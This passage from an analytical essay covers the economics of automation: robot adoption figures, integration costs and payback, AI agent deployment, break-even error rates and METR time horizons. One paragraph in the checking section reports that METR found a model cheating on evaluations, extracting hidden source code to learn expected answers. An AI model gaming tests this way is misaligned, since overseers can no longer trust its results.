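| World | 603,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| World without China | 249,000 | roughly none |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |

China accounted for practically all of the growth in 2025. The rest of the world installed slightly fewer robots than the whole world, including China, had installed ten years earlier. Within China, electronics makers bought the most robots (96,400), followed by car makers (78,900) and the metal and machinery industry (78,700). Demand can swing sharply from year to year. Installations in the Chinese food industry rose 86% in 2024 and then fell 37%. IFR expects the Chinese market as a whole to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

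Many new robots replace old ones. Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, but the world's stock grew by about 400,000, or 9%, to 5 million. The other 200,000 or so must have replaced robots that went out of use. A plant that swaps an old welding robot for a new one adds to the installation figures without changing the stock or the adoption share.

Most of the remaining growth can come from plants that already have robots. A plant with 40 robots that buys 40 more adds as many robots as 20 plants that each buy their first two, but it doesn't change the share of plants with robots. The number of robots in German manufacturing grew by 44% between 2014 and 2018, and new users contributed 13 of those 44 percentage points. By 2018 these new users made up about 37% of the plants with robots but owned around 9% of the robots. Existing users also accounted for most of the growth in the motor vehicle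 industry.

Elsewhere, most of the growth came from plants that had owned no robots in 2014. In electrical equipment, the number of robots roughly quadrupled. Outside manufacturing, where the typical user had a single robot, the number grew by 132%, and newcomers contributed 114 of those percentage points.

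## What does it cost to put a capability to work, and who can pay?

In German manufacturing, most of the growth in robot numbers came from plants that already had robots. Such a plant usually has safety procedures, machines that can exchange signals with a robot, and technicians who can program one. A plant buying its first robot has to pay for all of this. Its integration costs, meaning everything it spends beyond the purchase price to make the system work in its workplace, are often higher than the price of the robot itself.

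### What a robot costs to install

Manufacturers sell robots as bare arms. An arm that loads metal parts into a machine tool also needs a gripper that fits the part, and fixtures that hold each part in the same place so the arm can find it. Fences or sensors have to keep people out of its reach. An engineer, often from a specialist firm called an integrator, programs the movements, connects the arm to the machine tool and tests the whole system until it runs reliably. Operators and maintenance staff need training. The ranges below come from *Industrial Robot Integration*, an engineering firm's guide for customers, so they reflect one seller's experience. The last row is their sum.

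| Part of the cell | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Arm and controller | $40,000–90,000 |
| Gripper and other tooling | $12,000–40,000 |
| Fixtures and part presentation | $10,000–30,000 |
| Guarding and safety scanners | $8,000–25,000 |
| Controls, integration and programming | $35,000–80,000 |
| Commissioning and training | $6,000–15,000 |
| Total | $111,000–280,000 |

In an older trade-journal article, *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (2010), Soska, an engineer with 36 years in robotics, estimated that the arm makes up around 25% of a robot system's total cost. For example, an $80,000 arm needs perhaps another $200,000 before it can work in production. At one aerospace company, a $100,000 robot ended up costing $400,000. Soska's budgeting worksheets include items that buyers easily overlook, such as spare parts, freight, manuals and compressed air. Some suppliers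 kept their bids low by quoting the controller, or even the robot's wrist, as an optional extra.

The worksheets don't include lost production, although installing a robot on an existing production line can interrupt production. If a stopped line costs its owner $5,000 a day (an invented figure), a stoppage of ten working days adds $50,000 to the cost of the robot.

Newer estimates vary widely. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024), a research paper, puts integration at four to five times the cost of the hardware in some projects, which would make the hardware 17 to 20% of the total. In *Time and Money*, a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman gave a similar rule of thumb of four to six times the price of a small arm that costs $20,000 to $25,000. The Robot Report estimates that including software, peripherals and engineering triples the value of the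 robot market, which would make robots about a third of the total. These sources cover different sizes of robot and define hardware and integration differently, so they can't show whether the arm's share has fallen since 2010.

Installation can be much cheaper when the task needs little equipment. *Models Matter* (2026) puts the cost of a research set-up at about $60,000, half of it for an arm with its gripper and controller. The researchers needed no camera system, custom tooling or cell integration, though they note that industrial installations typically do. Electricity came to about $800 over the robot's lifetime.

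Engineering stays expensive because each site is different. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* describes a project in which the site changed after the integrator had designed the system, leaving a pole in the robot's path. For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed nine robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. One robot maker counted 17 to 20 different protocols by which factory machines communicate. Safety approval applies to the whole set-up, not just the arm. An electronics manufacturer had bought almost only collaborative robots, which are meant to work beside people without a cage, but kept them all behind Plexiglass because the parts they handled had sharp edges.

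A maker of power tools and appliances told Sanneman and colleagues that many companies get rid of their robots when a production line closes, because a new arm is relatively cheap. This suggests that the arm is not the main expense. Common standards would make reuse easier, but *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that researchers still describe them as lacking.

### When a robot pays for itself

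A simple test of the investment is the payback period, the installed cost divided by the annual net saving. Suppose Soska's $280,000 cell saves $60,000 a year in wages on each shift and costs $10,000 a year to run. With one shift, the net saving is $50,000 a year, so payback takes 5.6 years. A second shift raises the net saving to $110,000 and a third to $170,000, while the installed cost stays the same.

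| Years to pay back | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price ($280,000) | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Arm at half price ($240,000) | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Everything except the arm at half price ($180,000) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Halving the price of the arm saves $40,000, while halving the other costs saves $100,000. If owners insist on payback within two years, the cheaper arm doesn't change any owner's decision in this example. Three-shift plants would have bought at full price, and two-shift plants would still just miss that limit. Cheaper integration would get the two-shift plants under it. A one-shift plant wouldn't buy even if the arm were free, because the other $200,000 would take four years to recover.

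The calculation assumes that the plant keeps making the same part. If the part changes every two years, and each change needs $40,000 of new fixtures and programming, the one-shift plant saves only $30,000 a year and payback takes more than nine years. The power-tool maker told Sanneman and colleagues that automation makes sense only for large production volumes, because setting up a line takes so long. Small manufacturers tend to make many different products in small batches, so they pay for new setups more often and spread the cost of each over fewer units.

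Manufacturing Dive reports that the US Small Business Administration has created or expanded loan programmes for manufacturers, and quotes a call for more public capital to help them automate. A $280,000 loan at 8% interest over seven years costs about $54,000 a year. After repayments, the two-shift plant would still come out ahead by $56,000 a year, so a loan solves its problem if all it lacks is cash. The one-shift plant would lose about $4,000 a year.

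Some buyers recoup their investment in much less than 5.6 years. *A Time to Act* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, quotes paybacks of 1.2 to 2 years at companies with 150 to 200 employees, and two to five years at companies with 200 to 500. *Best Practices for the Integration of Collaborative Robots into Workcells* (Horst, Marvel and Messina, 2021), a US government guide for small manufacturers, gives a payback of about one year for several kinds of work when a leading integrator does the installation. According to the guide, a small firm may be unable to afford an experienced integrator or find one nearby.

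These short paybacks come from robots that companies chose to install, presumably on the most suitable jobs. They are good evidence that a mid-sized company can find one profitable use for a robot, but only weak evidence that robots would be profitable in the rest of its factory. The longer payback at the larger companies doesn't fit the simple arithmetic. Those companies may have already automated the easy jobs, or may accept slower returns.

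Wage savings are also only part of the benefit. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found that among Irish firms that used robots in 2022, 71% gave high precision as a reason and only 31% gave high labour costs. In the United States, the Census Bureau found that about half of the firms using robots wanted to automate human tasks, and a little over 40% wanted to improve their goods or services. Calculating the payback period from wage savings alone therefore overestimates it for many buyers.

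### Who buys robots

Large plants and firms are far more likely to use robots, as expected from the arithmetic. The American plant figures below, and those from the 2023 survey of firms, come from *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay based on Census Bureau data. NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science and engineering, publishes an official table for 2016–18, *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*. The Canadian row comes from Chatti, Di Marco and Li (2024), *Robotics Technologies Adoption*, which mainly counts robots with cameras or AI.

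| | Smallest group | Share using robots | Largest group | Share using robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing plants, 2022 | 5 workers or fewer | 1.6% | 1,000 or more | 41% |
| US firms, 2016–18 | 1–4 workers | 1.2% | 25,000 or more | 26% |
| US firms, 2023 survey | 1–4 workers | 0.8% | 25,000 or more | 21.5% |
| Canadian firms, 2022 | 10–99 workers | 1.6% | 250 or more | 9.1% |

The figures for the largest American firms are rough. In 2016–18, 38% of them said they didn't know whether they used robots, and the 2023 figure comes from only 362 firms.

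Large plants would be more likely than small ones to have a robot even if installation cost nothing, because they have more places where one might be useful. Suppose that every group of five workers has a 1.6% chance of having a robot, whatever the size of the plant. A plant with 1,000 workers has 200 such groups, so its chance of having at least one robot would be 1 − 0.984²⁰⁰, or 96%. The real figure is 41%. The raw gap between small and large plants is therefore weak evidence about cost.

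Robots per worker are a better test, because a plant doesn't score higher merely by having more workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that robots per worker also rise with the size of the plant. Plant size strongly predicted robot use, and once they had taken it into account, the size of the firm that owns the plant had no effect or a negative one. A small plant apparently doesn't benefit from having a rich owner, though it presumably would if lack of money were the main obstacle. This suggests that the volume of work at one site matters more than the ability to pay.

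Leaving out firms that have no use for robots also makes the comparison fairer. Among firms in the 2023 survey that called robots applicable to their business, 19% of the smallest used them, against 79% of the largest. For specialised software the figures were 78% and 92%. Software use had less room to rise, but robots still show the larger gap when measured by odds (users divided by non-users). The odds of using robots were roughly 15 times higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, while the odds of using software were about three times higher. A small firm can install the same accounting program as a large one, but its robot needs its own fixtures and programming.

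Nearby expertise seems to help too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for "robot hubs", metropolitan and smaller urban areas whose factories use unusually many robots for their mix of industries. An area with at least one integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a hub than an area with none. A local integrator can visit cheaply and has probably solved similar problems for other factories nearby. But the researchers warn that the correlation is not necessarily causal. Integrators also have good reason to set up where factories already want robots, and data from a single year can't separate the two explanations.

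*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used a long-running Spanish survey to compare firms that later bought robots with those that did not. The future buyers were already larger, more productive and more likely to export. Among firms of the same size, those with more skilled workers were less likely to adopt robots, probably because their work was harder to automate. Deng and colleagues cite a Chinese study by Fan, Hu and Tang in which higher minimum wages also encouraged firms to adopt robots.

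Koch and colleagues estimated how robots affected the firms that bought them by comparing changes at those firms with changes at other firms, giving more weight to the ones that had been similar to the buyers beforehand. Within four years, robots raised output by 20 to 25% and employment by around 10%, and cut labour costs as a share of output by five to seven percentage points. A firm gains this much only if it can sell the extra goods, which may be why productivity rose only at firms that exported. Some of the sales came from competitors. The study estimates that when robot users account for half of an industry's sales, the other firms have lost about 10% of their jobs.

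These gains probably overstate what a typical non-adopter would get. The weighting corrects for differences the survey measured, such as size and productivity, but not for those it didn't, such as whether a manager knew that a large order was coming.

### Does the work suit robots?

The rival explanation for low adoption is that most work doesn't suit today's robots. ITIF's *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* (2025) reports that 55% of manufacturers in the 2023 American survey said robots were not applicable to their business. Another 21% didn't know, 14% called robots applicable but didn't use them, and 8.3% used them. In Canada, 94.7% of firms across many industries called robots irrelevant to their business.

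If every manufacturer that calls robots applicable used them, adoption would rise from 8.3% to about 22%. If those that answered "don't know" split the same way as the rest, it would reach about 29%. That is close to the 30% ceiling used earlier to estimate the lag in Germany, though the 29% counts American firms rather than German plants. By manufacturers' own account, removing every obstacle except unsuitable work would roughly triple adoption and still leave most of them without robots.

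Their account may be wrong. A workshop owner who has heard that installation costs $280,000 may tick "not applicable" for a job that a robot could do. ITIF finds the number of "not applicable" answers shockingly high, given how much robots have improved and fallen in price. But some very rich companies also leave work to people. A luxury car maker told Sanneman and colleagues that it had automated less of its final assembly because that work needs more flexibility. Other interviewees reported grippers that couldn't handle soft objects and camera systems that failed when the lighting changed slightly.

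Cost and suitability are hard to separate, since engineers can often automate an awkward task if a company spends enough. Soska describes companies that built so much intelligence into their systems that the investment never paid off, and advises leaving such jobs to people. Still, forecasts depend on which obstacle is larger, because cheaper integration would help the 14% of manufacturers that see a use for robots but have none, while firms that work with soft materials or constantly changing products need robots with new abilities.

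Chatti and colleagues found that among Canadian firms that had adopted robots, 26% of large firms reported serious difficulty integrating new technology with existing systems, compared with 19% of small ones. Large firms also complained more about disrupted production. This is some evidence that integration is not mainly a problem for small firms, but small firms that found it too difficult would mostly have given up, and so would not appear among the adopters.

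### The same arithmetic for computer vision

Like installing a robot arm, adapting software to a particular business can cost more than the work it would do is worth. A 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues estimated how often this happens for computer vision, in which software interprets images. Some of the researchers summarise the study in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*.

They started from the US government's list of tasks in each occupation and identified 414 that computer vision could in some way take over. They surveyed people who do these tasks about how well a system would have to perform. They then used earlier research on how accuracy depends on data and computing power to estimate what it would cost to adapt a general vision model to that standard. Finally, they compared this cost with the wages employers pay for the task.

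Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. This checking costs 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost. The bakery might not save even that much by automating it. The checking adds up to less than a third of one full-time job, so the bakery can't dismiss anyone and gains only if the bakers use the freed time well.

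The smallest workforce for which a system pays is

n = C / (w × s)

where C is the yearly cost of the system, w is the annual wage and s is the fraction of time that the task takes. If a system for checking ingredients cost $100,000 a year (an invented price), n would be 100,000 / (48,000 × 0.06), or about 35 bakers.

The researchers found that automation was worthwhile for tasks that make up 23% of the wages paid for vision work across the American economy. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a firm with more than a million couldn't justify automating the last 15%. Falling prices raise these shares slowly. Each equal increase requires the cost to fall by a similar multiple, so a drop from $100,000 to $10,000 has roughly the same effect as a drop from $10,000 to $1,000.

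Sharing a system between firms makes a much larger difference. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, automation would save money on tasks that account for as much as 88% of vision wages, nearly four times the original share. In the bakery example, 100 bakeries could share the $100,000 system for $1,000 a year each. But sharing helps only with the parts that every bakery can use. If each bakery also had to spend $15,000 a year on cameras, lighting and adjustments for its own ingredients, the system would still cost more than it saved.

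The 23% figure describes a technology that has since improved. It applies to systems that firms adapt with their own data, whereas a general-purpose model that follows written instructions can avoid much of that work. The study also assumes that the software replaces a worker and is equally accurate, so it leaves out systems that help people work faster and any savings from inspecting products more thoroughly than people do.

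### What an AI agent needs

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out work in several steps using other software. An agent that pays a company's suppliers has to read invoices from email, match them with purchase orders and enter payments in the accounting system. Somebody has to give it access to all three systems, and the oldest may be accessible only through the screens that clerks use. The data may also need cleaning, for instance if one supplier appears under four names.

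The company then has to decide what the agent may do alone and enforce those limits in the software. For example, it might let the agent pay a known supplier up to $1,000 but never change a bank account number. The company should also test the agent on old invoices with known right answers, including a few fraudulent ones. Staff need a procedure for cases the agent can't handle and a record of what it did. Managers also have to rearrange the clerks' jobs, or the company will pay for the agent without saving any money.

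*AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) lists much the same work: old systems, security, rules about data, approvals, monitoring and redesigned workflows. According to the note, many companies have found that a successful trial doesn't automatically lead to wide use, and some now have special teams of engineers to expand trials. Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that sells such services, and the note gives no cost figures. *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study* (Soileau and Harris, 2025) reports that the main obstacles to adopting six technologies, including AI, were the lack of a business case and gaps in workers' skills. Its survey had 117 responses, mostly from small manufacturers that heard of it through industry groups.

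How much the model's price matters depends on volume. Suppose a clerk's work costs $5 per invoice, the model's work costs $1, and integration costs $60,000. A firm with 6,000 invoices a year saves $24,000 annually and recovers the integration cost in 2.5 years. If the model became free, the firm would still need two years. A firm with 60,000 invoices a year saves $240,000 annually, so it would recover even twice the integration cost in six months.

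These invented figures leave out the cost of mistakes and of checking for them. They also assume that each firm pays for its own integration. A supplier can instead build a connection to a popular accounting package once and sell it to thousands of small firms, just as vision suppliers could serve a whole industry. Nomura and Tatsumi expect costs to fall as companies reuse what they learned from earlier installations, and agents may eventually do part of the integration themselves. Small firms that use standard software could therefore adopt agents sooner than larger firms whose systems were custom-built decades ago.

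## How reliable must a system be before it can replace a person?

An agent that charges $1 to process an invoice, when a person would charge $5, saves nothing if it sends too many payments to the wrong supplier. The acceptable error rate depends on the price difference, how often people make mistakes, and how much a mistake costs.

### The break-even error rate

An AI system working alone is worth using when its price plus its expected losses come to less than a person's:

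a + pL < h + qL

Here a is what the AI charges for the task and h is what a person charges, p and q are their error rates, and L is the loss from one error. Rearranging gives the highest error rate the AI can have:

p < q + (h − a)/L

Suppose a person does a task for $20 and gets 1% of cases wrong, while an AI does it for $1.

| Loss per error | Highest acceptable AI error rate | The same if the AI were free |
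|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 21% |
| $1,000 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| $10,000 | 1.19% | 1.20% |

The reliability threshold, meaning the success rate at which the system becomes the cheaper choice, is therefore 80% in the top row and nearly 99% in the bottom one. An AI can be far less reliable than a person and still be the better buy if its mistakes are cheap. If they are expensive, it has to be about as reliable as the person, and cutting its price makes almost no difference. Driverless cars are an extreme example of the second case.

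The formula assumes that an AI's errors cost as much as a person's. If the AI's errors cost twice as much, perhaps because they go unnoticed for longer, the limit in the bottom row falls to 0.6%, which is below the person's error rate.

### What a human check is worth

Checking lets a firm use a mediocre system long before the system could work alone. Suppose someone checks the AI's work for $5 a task and catches 90% of the errors, and a person redoes each task found faulty for $20. With $10,000 at stake and an AI failure rate of p, the cost per task is 6 + p(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10,000), or 6 + 1,018p dollars. A person working alone costs $120, counting expected losses. The AI can therefore fail about 11% of the time before it costs more than the person, which is about nine times as often as without a check.

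It also gives the firm a reason to keep the checker. A check saves p × 0.9 × $9,980 on average, which is more than its $5 cost until the AI makes fewer than one error in about 1,800 tasks. That error rate is less than a twentieth of the 1.19% at which the AI first beat an unaided person. A firm can therefore spend years with a system good enough to replace the person who did the task but not the person who checks it. With only $100 at stake, a check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 7%.

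A steady catch rate of 90% is optimistic, because people get worse at spotting errors as errors get rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who checks 60 tasks a day for an AI that makes an error once in 1,800 tasks will encounter one every 30 working days on average. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check.

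A model can also learn to get around automated checks. METR (2026), the AI evaluation group, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A firm that relies on software tests to catch its agent's errors may count this sort of result as a success.

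### Errors over many steps

Most jobs have several steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all the steps in a twenty-step job succeed 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9% per step, this rises to 98%.

The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes. A programmer's first attempt often fails, and the error message shows what to fix. If an agent fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a 1% error rate per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and a twenty-step task again succeeds 98% of the time. This doesn't help with irreversible steps, such as sending a payment. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

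Compounding also affects where a firm should put its checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, in which a person checks only the last step of a chain of AI steps. A longer chain adds no checking cost, but its final output is less likely to be right.

In a simplified version with invented prices, a job has five steps, a check costs $5 and finds every error, and the AI can retry for free. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, checking every step costs about $28 per finished job, and checking only the end costs about $8. At 60% per step, the costs are about $42 and $64. Checking only the end becomes cheaper once each step succeeds more than about 67% of the time. An improvement from 60% to 65% therefore changes little, whereas one from 65% to 70% removes the need for four of the five checks.

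Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on how people use AI. The steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and AI does fewer of the steps suited to it in occupations where those steps are scattered through the workflow. However, the order of the steps came from a language model rather than from observing people at work.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the answers. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR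 fits a logistic curve to the results:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

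OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. A correction to the curve-fitting in March lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours and raised the 80% figure slightly. The tasks then became too easy to measure longer horizons well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

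*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably refers to the usual 50% success rate.

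The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, treating the time people take to complete each task as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

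A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a firm could tell in advance which tasks the model would always complete, it could automate those and leave the others to people.

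### The constant-hazard model

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, so what matters for replacing people is the horizon at 99% or so. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes are those a person would need. This chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, success halves with every further h minutes, just as a radioactive sample decays:

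success(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task that an agent completes with success rate s is then h × log₂(1/s). This is 0.32h at 80% and 0.0145h at 99%. METR's own curve gives different lengths, which depend on how steep the curve is. In its 2025 paper, METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the right-hand column below uses a factor of five.

| For an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
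|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 23% |

If the $20 task from earlier takes a person 20 minutes, this agent would fail at it 1.4% of the time under constant hazard and 3.4% on the logistic curve. Both rates are easily low enough when an error costs $100. When an error costs $10,000, both rates exceed the 1.19% limit, even though the agent can do half of all two-day tasks.

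METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If so, an agent that fails too many 30-minute tasks may fail nearly as many 2-minute ones, and both columns overestimate how much breaking work into short tasks would help.

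Ord found that the constant-hazard model fitted METR's first data well, but it implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and METR measured a larger gap. Later fits by Hamilton suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on, more so for people than for AI, and in 2026 Ord accepted that it probably does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which recounts this history, shows that METR's success curves can't settle whether the hazard is constant.

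Success rates at different task lengths are measured on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a single task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per hour within each task. Its overall success rate would fall from 75% on one-hour tasks to 62% on two-hour tasks, but only from 47.1% at nine hours to 46.7% at ten, because by then it would already be failing nearly all the hard tasks, those with the one-hour half-life. A forecaster who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task.

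Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao analyzed repeated runs in METR's older data, the hazard appeared to rise during a task for each of the five most capable models. This result assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one.

Zhao then tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. An open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model's success rate on the shared steps was also lower in the longer task, by 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the results show that an agent's error rate per step can depend on the length of the whole job, so a firm can't work out the success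 rate for a job by testing each step separately and multiplying the results.

### Consistency and predictability

An average success rate leaves out much of what an employer needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it recognises when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad its failures are. The paper argues that better capability doesn't automatically improve any of these, so each needs its own test.

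An invoice agent with 90% accuracy could be useful or useless, depending on whether the firm can tell which invoices it is likely to get wrong. If it fails only on handwritten invoices, the firm can send those to a clerk and let the agent process the rest unsupervised. If it fails on a random tenth, someone has to check every invoice. An agent that reliably flagged its own doubtful cases would be nearly as good as one that failed only on handwritten invoices.

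METR's data suggest that agents are quite consistent on a given task. According to Zhao, Fithian's analysis found that repeated runs of one model on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. This makes failures easier to anticipate, but it also means that a firm can't make an agent reliable just by running it several times. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, the majority of three independent runs would be correct 97% of the time, but only 90% if the failures are always on the same tasks.

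### Tests on realistic work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear right answers, and the people timed for the human baseline had no prior knowledge of the project. Most office work isn't like this. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

Two benchmarks from 2025 show how much a system's score depends on what counts as success. GDPval, from OpenAI, tests single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. At its launch, expert graders rated the best model's work as good as a professional's, or better, in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether a client would accept an agent's work on complete freelance projects. The best agent passed 2.5% of them. These scores are from models more than a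 year old, but they show that a model can match a professional about half the time on a well-specified document and still almost never deliver a whole project. GDPval's score also can't be read as an error rate, because work rated worse than a professional's may still be usable.

Current models have improved greatly but still fall short on this kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. For one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models scored "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

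OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). As reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or less, whereas METR's newest tests put the best models' horizon at about a week.

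### Does reliability improve as fast as peak capability?

METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If that is right, an agent that succeeds at 50% of tasks of a given length will reach high reliability on them after a fixed number of horizon doublings. Under constant hazard, reaching 99% takes 6.1 doublings. That is about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, and less than two years at the recent pace of 3.6 months. On the logistic curve in the table, it takes 7.7 doublings, or between two and four and a half years at the same two rates.

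The gap may instead be widening. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was around a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter to a sixth for earlier models. The method could explain part of this change. METR (2026) explains in a January note that both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so better performance on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

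Evidence from inside AI companies is less favourable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The benchmark-based estimates are partly extrapolated from other test scores. Staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the internal figures are roughly right, an estimate of two to four years based on METR's tests is too short for ordinary research work.

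## What do driverless cars and medical imaging show about the wait after a successful demonstration?

A machine has to be about as reliable as a person before it can take over a job where a mistake can kill someone. Driving and reading medical scans are both such jobs, and companies that want to automate them usually also need a regulator's permission. Engineers had shown by 2007 that cars could drive themselves through a mock town, and by 2017 that software could match radiologists on some chest X-rays. Forecasts that machines would soon do the whole job were years too early in both fields.

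### From the desert to paid rides

In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. DARPA held its 2007 contest at a disused air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars, and six finished. Google recruited from the teams that won in 2005 and 2007 and started its own driverless car project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo in 2016.

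A blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype in October 2015. Two years later Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Its paid service there started in 2018 with safety drivers aboard, and it opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. Forecasts from those years look like this today:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will ride within five years | The public could hail a driverless car after eight years, in part of the Phoenix area |
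| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within about four years, enough for a million trips a day | Perhaps 600,000 trips a week in September 2026 |
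| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with a staff member in each car |

Cruise was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. That month, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless driving nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

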